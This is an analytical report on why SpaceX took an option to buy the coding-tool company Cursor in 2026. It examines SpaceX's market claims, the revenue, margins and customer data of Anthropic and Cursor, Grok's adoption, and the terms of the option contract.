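SpaceX made its largest claim about business customers in its estimate of the markets it might serve. SpaceX puts its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, which it believes is the largest "in human history", and assigns $26.5 trillion of this to AI. The AI total has four parts:

| AI market | SpaceX's estimate |
|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion |
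| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |

A company's total addressable market is the revenue it would have if every possible customer bought that kind of product from it. Analysts usually estimate this by multiplying the number of possible buyers by the amount each might spend. The method works reasonably well for home internet, where analysts can count households and look up their current bills, but badly for AI that does office work, because most of that spending does not exist yet. An analyst might instead start with the wages companies pay for work that AI could do, and assume that AI will take over some share of that work.

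The estimated market size then depends almost entirely on the assumed share. In a hypothetical case where the relevant wages came to $45 trillion, a share of one half would give a market of $22.5 trillion, while a share of one twentieth would give $2.25 trillion. SpaceX's estimate of $22.7 trillion is about a fifth of the world's yearly economic output, even though it leaves out China and Russia, so it must include much more than what companies now spend on software. SpaceX says that some of its market figures depend on management's own calculations, and warns readers "not to give undue weight" to such information.

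The size of the claimed AI market is very weak evidence of sales. It includes everything that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft might sell, has no clear connection to what Grok could do in 2026, and would be just as large if Grok had no business customers. The AI segment's 2025 revenue was about one eight-thousandth of that market, and most of it did not come from enterprise applications.

The estimate is useful mainly as evidence of what SpaceX wanted investors to think about. It put the business market at 30 times the size of the consumer subscription market, although SpaceX's own AI subscribers were mostly consumers. This supports the idea that SpaceX was selling its shares partly on the promise of business AI. With so few sales to back up that promise, it had an obvious use for Cursor.

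SpaceX's plans were less one-sided. The prospectus's list of growth strategies for AI starts with earning more from consumers, followed by earning more from X and then winning more companies and governments as customers. SpaceX also says that "in the next few years" it will focus on earning more from its existing AI users. The order of a list proves little, but the company does not seem to have decided to abandon consumer chat. SpaceX and Tesla were still developing Macrohard, an AI agent platform that was one of SpaceX's most ambitious business products.

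### What SpaceX wanted from Cursor

SpaceX put Cursor near the front of the prospectus, as the first item under recent developments, ahead of the Anthropic lease. It called the partnership "a compelling extension" of its strategy to own the computers, the models and the applications that people use. Commentators who expected Cursor to feature in the pitch to investors were right on that point.

Data is the reason SpaceX explains in most detail. It says programming produces "context-rich, verifiable data". A computer can run code and check whether it passes its tests, so a model in training can get a clear result for each attempt. Answers in ordinary conversation are much harder to grade automatically. SpaceX also valued Cursor's records of developers' requests, revisions and design choices. Under the agreement, Cursor would contribute staff, data and technical knowledge in return for computing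 power.

SpaceX also mentioned customers, but more cautiously. It wrote that it *expected* Cursor's data to improve its models, but that the partnership *may* help by "expanding the distribution of our AI capabilities". The difference could reflect SpaceX's priorities, or it could reflect the contract, since Cursor had already agreed to share data but SpaceX could not control what Cursor sold without buying the company. Another passage discusses Cursor under the heading of increasing sales to companies and governments, which suggests that SpaceX saw a commercial benefit too. But the benefit it described there was again a better Grok and, potentially, new models that the two companies would own together.

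SpaceX's prospectus describes Cursor, one of the fastest-growing software companies in the world, in surprisingly flat terms. SpaceX wrote that Cursor had "historically earned some revenue by providing services to customers", and that this revenue could "vary significantly" from past levels after a purchase. SpaceX reported that Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, but gave no sales figure in the same description.

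Granda was therefore right that SpaceX would leave out details about Cursor, and the missing sales figure counts against the idea that SpaceX arranged the deal to impress investors. But SpaceX had only an option to buy Cursor and had completed only preliminary checks of its business, so SpaceX's lawyers may not have wanted to put Cursor's sales figures in a document for which SpaceX could be sued. Press reports had already made Cursor's growth well known, and SpaceX could benefit from them without repeating the numbers.

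## What Anthropic and Cursor earned from coding

SpaceX left Cursor's sales out of its prospectus, and Anthropic had published no accounts when SpaceX made its offer. Commentators who called AI coding lucrative in April 2026 were therefore relying on annualized revenue figures that the sellers had announced or that reporters had heard from insiders. Sales were certainly growing very fast, but Anthropic had made an operating loss in the first quarter of the year, and Cursor was probably spending more to serve its customers than they paid.

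The evidence on Anthropic is now much firmer, because in October the company filed a prospectus for its own IPO, and in November it added third-quarter results. Cursor was private until August, and its unaudited figures come from the press and research firms.

### Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue

Claude Code and Cursor were about the same size at the end of 2025. Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue that November, according to the investor site InterCapital. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put the figure at more than $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. Claude Code's weekly users had also doubled over those six weeks, so most of the growth came from new users rather than higher spending by existing ones.

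Axios reported in *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) that Anthropic's annualized revenue from all its products was $14 billion at the time. Claude Code brought in about 18 percent of that total and a somewhat larger share of the growth. Anthropic had added about $5 billion in annualized revenue since the end of December, and at least $1.25 billion of that, or a quarter, came from Claude Code.

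The published figures, in billions of dollars of annualized revenue, are:

| | Anthropic, all products | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | – | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 1.2 | 1.2 |
| February 2026 | 14 | over 2.5 | 2 |
| March | 19–20 | – | – |
| April | over 30 | – | 3 |
| Late May to June | 47 | – | 4 |

Anthropic's March and April totals come from Galileo Research (2026), an anonymous investment memo that cites Bloomberg and the company for the April figure. The $47 billion total comes from AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*. Claude Code's figure for the end of 2025 is an upper limit, based on its revenue then doubling to $2.5 billion.

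Estimates of Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue in April, the month of the Cursor deal, vary widely. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* gives 8 percent, but it seems to have divided Claude Code's annualized revenue in February ($2.5 billion) by Anthropic's in April ($30 billion). That would be right only if Claude Code had stopped growing in February, after doubling in six weeks. AI Tool Briefing puts the share that spring at between 50 and 60 percent. For April that would mean at least $15 billion, so Claude Code would have grown at least sixfold in two months while the rest of Anthropic's revenue grew by less than a third. If Claude Code had kept its February share of 18 percent, it would have been earning about $5.4 billion a year in April. This is also a guess, but a more plausible one, because it requires only that Claude Code grew at the same rate as the rest of Anthropic's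 business.

Anthropic's coding revenue and its enterprise revenue are different, though commentators often treated them as the same. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from enterprise customers, according to Galileo Research, but that figure covers everything those customers used Claude for, not only coding. It would include an insurer that uses Claude to read claims and exclude a freelance programmer who pays $100 a month for Claude Code.

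Claude Code's revenue is only part of what Anthropic earns from coding. Anthropic also charges other companies for each use of its API, an interface that lets them build Claude into their own software. By March 2025 the API brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor*, and Claude was the default model in several coding tools, including Cursor. Cursor's payments for Claude were coding revenue for Anthropic but were not included in Claude Code's figure.

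Coding's share in February was therefore at least 18 percent, and may have been much larger. Even the minimum was large by xAI's standards, since Claude Code's $2.5 billion was more than six times the roughly $380 million that Grok might have earned in 2025. But a commentator who pointed to Anthropic's $30 billion as the market that Cursor would open up was including a lot of work unrelated to programming.

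### When Anthropic became profitable

Anthropic's prospectus contains the quarterly results that were missing in April. The figures for 2026 are unaudited, as noted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but the company faces the same legal risk as SpaceX if they are false. The adjusted margin in this table leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions:

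| | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ million | 4,731 | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Operating profit or loss, $ million | −1,667 | 974 | −567 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Computing and infrastructure, share of revenue | about 72% | about 48% | 58% |

In the last full quarter before the Cursor deal, Anthropic lost 35 cents for every dollar of revenue. Its adjusted margins had been much worse in every earlier quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). So Anthropic, whose success supposedly prompted SpaceX to buy Cursor, had not yet shown that it could make a profit. SpaceX's AI segment did far worse, losing about three dollars for every dollar of revenue in the same quarter.

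Anthropic's results improved almost as soon as SpaceX announced the deal. Anthropic had told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and it beat both figures. Revenue grew 144 percent quarter over quarter, while spending on computing grew only about 64 percent. Commentators had called the business lucrative in April, which was slightly premature but proved correct.

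Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo quotes the company attributing this mainly to $5 billion of computing used under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether selling Claude makes money.

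Some of Anthropic's computing spending went to SpaceX under a lease. At the agreed rate of $1.25 billion a month, the lease would cost Anthropic $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to 38 percent of what it spent on computing and infrastructure from July to September. Over a year, the lease would bring SpaceX $15 billion, nearly four times Cursor's annualized revenue in June.

These figures allow only an estimate of Anthropic's gross margin. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used computing data to estimate it at about 44 percent for the second quarter, which now looks low. Computing and infrastructure took up about 48 percent of revenue, including spending unrelated to answering customers, such as developing new models. Anthropic would therefore have kept at least 52 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing its customers used. PitchBook could still be right if other direct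 costs, such as commissions to cloud companies, came to 8 cents or more.

These results cover the whole company. Sacra's *Anthropic* splits revenue by how customers paid, with 79 percent from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026. Claude Code earns money both ways, and the two may differ considerably in profitability. A business charged by usage pays more as it adds to Anthropic's costs, while a subscriber on a flat monthly plan can run an agent for hours at no extra charge until reaching the plan's limit. No published figure shows whether coding is more or less profitable than Anthropic's average.

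The customer figures support Olson's argument that an AI company should go after customers who pay. In the year to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Grok's users in early 2026 were mostly like these smaller customers, but few of them paid.

### Cursor's revenue

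Cursor's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $4 billion in about seven months, according to a June 2026 article for investors by Finimize Analyst Desk. It would therefore have reached $1 billion around November 2025. Sacra puts it at $1.2 billion at the end of that year, and The Decoder puts it at $2 billion in February and $3 billion by the end of April. Sacra also gives the $4 billion figure, though it misprints the year as 2025. Cursor's annualized revenue was only $200 million in April 2025, so it grew twentyfold in about fourteen months.

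Based on these figures, PitchBook's April estimate of $2 billion appears to have been about two months out of date. Cursor's revenue was probably closer to $3 billion when SpaceX agreed the price, which lowers the revenue multiple from 30 to around 20.

Businesses provided about $2.6 billion of Cursor's annualized revenue in June. Some reports give this figure as the company's total, probably because they left out the word "business". If it were the total, revenue would have fallen by $400 million since the end of April, but every other account shows it rising. If the June figures of $2.6 billion from businesses and $4 billion in total are both right, businesses provided 65 percent of revenue and individuals the remaining $1.4 billion. The split is approximate because the two figures may not cover exactly the same month.

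Finimize Analyst Desk reported that more than 50,000 businesses used Cursor, so the average business was paying at most about $52,000 a year. That is enough to equip a team of programmers and far more than a few people trying out the tool would cost. A small number of very large customers could be raising the average, but Cursor evidently had real corporate sales, which the earlier claim about half of the Fortune 500 could not establish.

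Cursor also had more revenue than the business it was joining. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes Grok and all the advertising on X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, or $3.3 billion a year at that pace. Cursor's annualized revenue had passed that by June. Sacra estimated Grok's own AI revenue for 2025 at about $500 million, somewhat more than SpaceX's accounts imply, and Cursor's annualized revenue was eight times Sacra's estimate. Improving Grok's sales could not plausibly have brought SpaceX as much revenue from businesses in the same time.

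### Why Cursor lost money on its sales

Sacra estimated Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20 percent. At that margin, Cursor would spend $4.8 billion serving customers on $4 billion in annual sales, losing $800 million before paying engineers or salespeople. It had to pay a model maker every time a customer sent a request to an outside model.

The losses reportedly came mostly from individual subscribers, while Cursor made a positive margin on its enterprise accounts. If that was true in June, and Sacra's estimate applied to the same period, 65 percent of revenue at least broke even and the other 35 percent accounted for the entire loss. Cursor would then have spent at least $157 to serve individuals for every $100 they paid. The two reports may describe different months, though, and Cursor's margins could have changed quickly as models became cheaper.

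Flat monthly prices are the likely cause. A subscription brings in the same amount whether a developer uses it twice a week or all day, and the heaviest users are probably the most eager to subscribe. In 2025 Cursor tried to address this by replacing request limits with usage-based charges. A $20 plan then bought computing at model makers' API prices, enough for roughly 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, according to the job site Simplify. Some subscribers used up their allowance after a few prompts and faced unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive apologized for explaining the change badly and offered refunds for surprise charges incurred over almost three weeks.

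Even the new plan left Cursor with little profit. If a customer pays $20 and uses $20 worth of Claude at Anthropic's list prices, Cursor earns nothing unless Anthropic gives it a discount. Without a discount, it makes money only when customers leave part of their allowance unused.

Coding agents made each task more expensive. Model makers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and an agent may read the same files many times while it looks for a bug, edits the code and runs the tests. At the late 2026 prices that Sacra lists, a task in which an agent reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $10 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and $5 with Sonnet 5.5, before discounts for text the model has already processed. A developer on a $20 plan could use up the fee in two such tasks with Opus.

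Anthropic can do the same work for less because it pays for the computing rather than the list price. In the second quarter, computing cost it about 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so $10 of Claude cost less than $5 on average to provide. It could sell the work through Claude Code for $8 and still make money, while Cursor would lose $2 at that price. Anthropic also collected its usual margin whenever a Cursor customer chose Claude.

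### What a cheaper model would change

Cursor's own Composer model is built on Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, which means that Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, publishes the trained model for others to download, modify and run. Cursor could therefore pay only for computing when it used Composer, without adding to an outside model maker's profit.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Sacra estimates that $100 of sales cost $120 to serve, and the example assumes that all $120 went to outside model makers. The other numbers are invented, including Composer's cost, which is set at a quarter of an outside model's price for the same work.

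| | Outside models only | Composer takes 40% of the work | Composer takes only the cheap requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Paid to outside model makers | $120 | $72 | $96 |
| Cost of running Composer | $0 | $12 | $6 |
| Gross profit | −$20 | $16 | −$2 |
| Gross margin | −20% | 16% | −2% |

In the middle column, Composer does work for $12 that would otherwise have cost Cursor $48. The $36 saving turns a $20 loss into a $16 profit. In the last column, customers keep using Claude and GPT for the difficult, expensive tasks. Composer handles the same 40 percent of requests, but they account for only 20 percent of the cost, so Cursor still loses money.

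If Cursor moves a share *s* of its costs to a model priced at a fraction *r* of the outside price, serving $100 of sales costs 120 × (1 − *s*(1 − *r*)) dollars. Cursor breaks even when *s*(1 − *r*) equals one sixth. To break even, it has to move 22 percent of its costs to Composer if Composer is a quarter of the outside price, and 33 percent if it is half.

Both targets look reachable, so Cursor's negative margin was not a reason to avoid buying it. The margin helps explain why a company with $3 billion in annualized revenue would want SpaceX's computers so badly. It also complicates the commentators' argument, because SpaceX could buy Cursor's revenue in one transaction, but to make that revenue profitable it had to persuade customers to use Composer or Grok for work they had been giving to Claude and GPT. Granda expected this pressure to drive developers away.

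The savings in the example also leave out two costs. The first is training Composer, which is expensive but doesn't reduce the gross margin because companies usually count training as research. The second is the rent SpaceX loses when it runs Composer on its own chips in Colossus, since it can't lease those chips to Anthropic or another customer. SpaceX bears this cost even if it never appears in Cursor's accounts.

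### What annualized revenue leaves out

Anthropic's filing is a rare chance to check announced annualized revenue against reported results. Sacra puts annualized revenue at $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $67.8 billion, which fits those figures well.

Futurum Group had expected a much wider gap between Anthropic's announced revenue and its accounts. It warned that this gap might be the most discussed line in the prospectus, because companies can count sales made through a partner in different ways. If a customer buys $100 of Claude from Amazon's cloud marketplace and Amazon keeps part of it, Anthropic might report the full $100 or only what it receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the choice could change its reported revenue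 by billions of dollars. The close match for the third quarter suggests that Anthropic counts these sales in much the same way in its announcements and its accounts, but it doesn't show that Cursor's figures are equally reliable.

An accurate annualized revenue figure can still be a poor guide to a year's sales. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of $9 billion, about twice the $4.6 billion it earned that year. It then earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times the annualized figure.

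Usage-based pricing makes a single month's revenue a less reliable guide to annual revenue. Suppose a company normally spends $50,000 a month on a coding agent, but spends $200,000 in March to rewrite a payroll system. Its annualized spending in March is $2.4 million, but it will pay only $750,000 over the year. One such customer hardly affects a large seller's revenue, but if many start big projects in the same season after a better model comes out, a temporary increase could look like permanent growth.

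Most of Anthropic's customers could also cut their spending quickly. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the prospectus, an analyst called Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" of the company's growth but wanted to know how much of the revenue customers had committed to by contract. According to Sacra, at the end of September customers had committed to $13.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet earned, which was less than the company had taken in over the previous three months. The figure may leave out some pay-as-you-go contracts. So far, customers have been spending more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

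Prices can fall even when customers stay. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). An annualized figure based on June's prices would not have reflected this. The company also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, revenue it would lose by enforcing them.

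For Cursor, the most serious omission is the money it paid suppliers. Wired reported in September, in an article summarized by Simplify, that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and that OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion in annualized revenue from it. That is about a quarter of Cursor's annualized revenue in June, and OpenAI was only one of several model makers Cursor paid. A dollar of Cursor's sales was therefore worth much less to its owner than a dollar of Anthropic's.

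The same dollar can also appear in two companies' revenue. If an employer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 for Claude, the two companies together report $160 in revenue, although the employer spent only $100. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's would overstate what businesses were paying for AI.

Cursor's revenue can be added to Claude Code's without double counting, because Claude Code's figure excludes what Anthropic earned from Cursor. Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the three leading tools, had combined annualized revenue of about $5.5 billion in early 2026. That total uses Sacra's January figure of $1 billion for Codex. It leaves out GitHub Copilot and smaller products, and includes spending by individuals as well as businesses. It is still a more realistic measure of the market SpaceX was entering than Anthropic's $30 billion, and Cursor already accounted for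 more than a third of it.

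## What spending data and surveys show about business buyers

Buyers' card payments, invoices, log-ins and survey answers provide a check, independent of sellers' revenue announcements, on whether businesses were paying for AI coding in April 2026 and who received the money. But each source covers an unusual group of companies, and some count customers while others count dollars.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in April 2026

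The best-known data on business buyers comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for US businesses. Its monthly AI Index measures the share of Ramp customers that paid a particular AI company any amount that month, so a business that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

When SpaceX announced its option on April 21, the latest index covered March. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) put OpenAI at 35.2 percent of businesses that month and Anthropic at 30.6 percent. Anthropic took the lead in April, but Ramp did not announce this until May, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). So commentators writing in the week of the deal could cite Anthropic's fast growth, but not yet a lead in customers.

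| Share of Ramp's businesses paying | Anthropic | OpenAI | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | as first published |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | as first published |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | as first published |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | revised |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | revised |

Much of the jump between April and July comes from a revision to Ramp's figures. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) originally put Anthropic at 19.5 percent in January, but the changes reported in Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026) imply 21.7 percent for Anthropic and 41.1 percent for OpenAI that month. In the revised figures, Ramp still has Anthropic passing OpenAI in April.

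Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) warned that Ramp's customers lean more toward venture-backed technology firms than American companies as a whole, and Anthropic did best among such firms. In March it already led OpenAI by 66 percent to 59 percent among venture-backed firms, and by 63 percent to 54 percent in the information sector, which includes software. OpenAI led in every sector except information, finance and professional services. Anthropic's overall lead in April was only 2.1 points, so it might well have been behind in a sample with more ordinary firms. On the other hand, companies that bought Claude through Amazon's cloud presumably appear in Ramp's data as Amazon customers, so the data may undercount Anthropic's customers.

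Estimates of AI adoption among businesses can vary widely with the sample. Ramp found that 55.7 percent of businesses in its sample paid for AI in July, while a Census Bureau survey found that 21.6 percent of US businesses used it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares these sources with a McKinsey survey from May and June in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and more than a third worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

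Log-in records support Ramp's timing. Okta (2026), whose software lets employees open many programs with one company log-in, studied more than 20,000 organizations up to June 2026. In its data, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March and in monthly users in April. Okta counts log-ins rather than spending, and it leaves out companies that reach Claude or GPT through a cloud provider. But its data has little in common with card payments, so the similar dates make a narrow Anthropic lead that spring fairly believable.

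Neither company was the largest supplier. In Okta's data, Microsoft 365 had more than twice as many accounts as Anthropic and over ten times as many monthly users, although many of them presumably used it for email and documents. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding tool among the large companies it surveyed, and that 65 percent of them preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could. The venture firm a16z had invested in Cursor, so it had no obvious reason to favor Microsoft.

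Anthropic's lead was larger in spending than in number of customers. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a November study by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies and added its own market estimates. Anthropic's share of business spending on language model APIs rose from 40 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026, while OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures cover the whole year, so they are weaker evidence about April than Ramp's or Okta's.

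Of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI, 52 percent paid both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). That was encouraging for a latecomer like Grok, because a company could try it without giving up Claude. It also meant that Cursor's customers could leave quite easily.

### Why Cursor's share fell while its sales grew

Ramp's card data, unlike the AI Index, measures spending. Cursor received about 41 percent of what Ramp's cardholders spent on AI coding tools in June 2025 and about 26 percent in May 2026, when Claude Code received about 50 percent. Tech Jack Solutions' *The Application-Layer Trap* (2026) takes these figures from CNBC's report on the data.

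Cursor's revenue multiplied over the same period, which is possible because the market grew even faster. In this example the shares are Ramp's but the dollar amounts are invented:

| | June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All spending on coding tools | $100 | $315 |
| Cursor's share | 41% | 26% |
| Spending on Cursor | $41 | $82 |
| Spending on other tools | $59 | $233 |

Cursor's sales double, while its competitors' sales roughly quadruple. Buyers spend an extra $215 on coding tools, and Cursor gets $41 of it, or 19 percent. When Cursor's share falls this much, its sales grow only if the whole market grows by more than 58 percent.

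The actual market easily passed that mark. Cursor's annualized revenue at least tripled between June 2025 and the end of April. If Ramp's customers were typical, spending on coding tools grew almost fivefold.

Menlo found the same pattern on a larger scale. It estimated that US businesses would spend $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, 7.7 times as much as in 2025. Independent coding companies, including Cursor, Cognition, Factory and the app builder Lovable, grew to $10.1 billion, 2.9 times their 2025 total. These figures imply that the independents' share of the market fell from about 79 percent to 30 percent. Claude Code and Codex together grew from about $1 billion to $24 billion. The two groups add up to slightly more than the whole market even without GitHub Copilot, so Menlo probably overstates how completely Anthropic and OpenAI had taken over.

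The size of the market is less certain than the direction of Cursor's share. The research firm Gartner estimated in *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* (2026) that businesses were spending between $9.8 billion and $11 billion a year on coding agents as of April. If spending had run at about $10 billion a year until then, it would have had to average $46 billion a year over the other eight months to reach Menlo's total. Different definitions seem likelier to explain most of the gap. By Gartner's estimate, Cursor had between 18 and 31 percent of the market, depending on whether its sales to individuals count. Ramp's 26 percent falls within that range.

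Some published market shares greatly overstate Cursor's position because they leave out its main rivals. On a Ramp procurement page, 95 percent of organizations with a supplier in the "AI Coding Tools" category use Cursor. That figure barely moved while Claude Code was taking half of the spending, so the category evidently excludes tools made by the model companies. Moss (2026), which issues company cards in Europe, reports that Cursor received 85.1 percent of spending on "AI dev tools" from January to May 2026, and that Lovable was the second most widely used. Moss's customers spent only €883,197 on Cursor in those months. Both figures show that Cursor had beaten the other independent toolmakers, but by then its main competition came from the model companies.

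A smaller share doesn't mean Cursor was losing customers overall. In Okta's data, Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI each added more new business accounts from May 2025 than any established software company. Companies may have kept Cursor for their programmers while spending much more on agents that ran for hours in Claude Code. A few heavy spenders could also have changed the figures substantially. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers.

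In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that higher prices were driving businesses away from Cursor, some to open-source tools that cut their bills by as much as 97 percent. This report came after the fall to 26 percent, so it can't explain much of that drop.

By late 2026 Cursor was also far behind in the code its agents visibly produced. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts work on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, and attributes 83 percent of identifiable agent output to Claude Code. In one week in late October, Amplifying counted 1.6 million proposed code changes from Claude Code, 318,000 from Codex and 119,000 from Cursor's agents. The count covers only work in public projects that carries an agent's mark. Code that a developer accepts from Cursor in the editor and submits personally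 probably carries no mark, so the gap in actual use is likely smaller.

Cursor's falling share became a greater threat to its sales as the market slowed. Engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, which supports the commentators' belief that businesses were spending their AI money mainly on coding. But that spending had dropped from its summer highs, and total AI spending rose only 1.65 percent from September to October. At that pace, the market would grow about 22 percent in a year. If Cursor lost share as fast as it had before the deal, its sales would still fall by almost a quarter.

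The average price businesses paid per million tokens also fell, and by August it was 41 percent below its March peak, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Cheaper models could help Cursor's margins, but they make it harder for any seller to keep increasing revenue.

### How few businesses paid for Grok

The share of businesses paying xAI, which makes Grok, rose from 0.6 percent to 1.5 percent in July 2025, according to Ramp (2025). In Ramp's procurement data, the figure for that November was 8 percent, but only among organizations that already bought generative AI. Fewer than half of the businesses in the AI Index paid for any AI at the time, so 8 percent of buyers would be less than 4 percent of all businesses.

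By September 2026, 4.1 percent of Ramp's customers were paying SpaceX's AI company, so the April share was probably between 2 and 4 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for Anthropic. Grok's low share is more striking because Ramp's customers were quicker than most companies to try new AI products.

Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 95 percent of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2026, so xAI shared the remaining 5 percent with every other supplier. That measure would exclude Grok Business subscriptions, though nothing in SpaceX's own accounts suggested that they were large.

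Usage data from OpenRouter shows that developers tried Grok and then gave it up. One OpenRouter account gives them access to models from many companies, so they can switch from Grok to Claude with a small change to their software. Tunguz reported that xAI's traffic there grew to nearly 6 trillion tokens a week between August and November 2025, rivaling Anthropic's and OpenAI's. By April 2026 it had fallen 90 percent to 0.6 trillion, which he attributed to competition from Chinese and American models.

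Tunguz also wrote that Anthropic was processing more than 100 times as many tokens as xAI. That would be over 60 trillion a week, about ten times its volume five months earlier, when the two were close rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew a little over threefold in roughly the same period, so the ratio looks high, and xAI's decline is better evidence. OpenRouter's traffic includes hobbyists and leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. It also measures volume rather than revenue, and a cheap model can process many tokens without earning much. Still, these users could most easily choose Grok for its quality or price, and most of the traffic had gone elsewhere just before SpaceX made its offer for Cursor.

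In October, 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, up 2.2 points in a month, and Kharazian now expects a three-way race with Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp (2026) also ranks the unit fourth among the year's fastest-growing software companies, with Anthropic first and Cursor outside the top ten. But it was growing from a very small base, and in October it had only about one seventh as many paying businesses as Anthropic. The October figure also doesn't separate Grok from Cursor, which SpaceX had owned since August, so some of the new customers may have been paying for Cursor, which they already used.

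## The option contract and the disclosure rules for a listing

The data on sellers and buyers helps explain why SpaceX might have wanted a coding business, but not why it took an option in April instead of buying one outright. The contract is better evidence on that point because it tied the purchase to the listing. SpaceX could not exercise its option until after the IPO, unless the IPO slipped past the end of September. The companies signed the contract on April 19, two days before the announcement.

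### The April agreements

The companies signed two agreements that day. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing capacity, and the companies would work together to improve SpaceX's existing models, including Grok, and possibly develop new ones. Under the option agreement, SpaceX could buy Cursor for shares worth $60 billion. Cursor accepted "certain exclusivity obligations", which presumably stopped it from negotiating with other buyers. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* reports that the later merger agreement also describes the option as exclusive.

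Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, the option had a 30-day exercise window that opened seven trading days after SpaceX completed the IPO, or on September 30 if that came first. SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, so the window would have opened around June 24 and closed in late July. SpaceX would also have needed its board to approve the purchase before exercising the option.

The purchase was timed around the IPO but did not depend on it. The September date protected Cursor because, even if SpaceX had postponed its IPO indefinitely, it would still have had to either buy Cursor or pay it by the end of October. The contract also set a price for SpaceX's shares, based on the company's latest quarterly valuation, in case the purchase closed before the IPO.

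These dates fit poorly with Granda's view in April that SpaceX would buy Cursor only if the joint training produced a leading coding model. The window depended on the IPO, not on finishing a model, and would open only about nine weeks after the companies signed. SpaceX could have seen early results by then, but probably not a finished model.

### The $10 billion payment

Of the $10 billion cost of walking away, only $1.5 billion was a breakup fee, equal to 2.5 percent of the purchase price. The other $8.5 billion was a "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement. Commentators in April compared the full $10 billion to the largest breakup fees on record. Garfinkle (2026), in *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*, mentioned only the $1.5 billion, which makes walking away look much cheaper than it was.

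The larger fee's name suggests that it was payment for Cursor's work on the models, postponed until SpaceX decided whether to buy Cursor. If SpaceX did buy it, the fee would be pointless, because SpaceX would be paying its own subsidiary. Cursor would receive both fees if SpaceX ended the option agreement or broke it seriously enough for Cursor to end it. SpaceX could pay in shares before the IPO but only in cash afterward.

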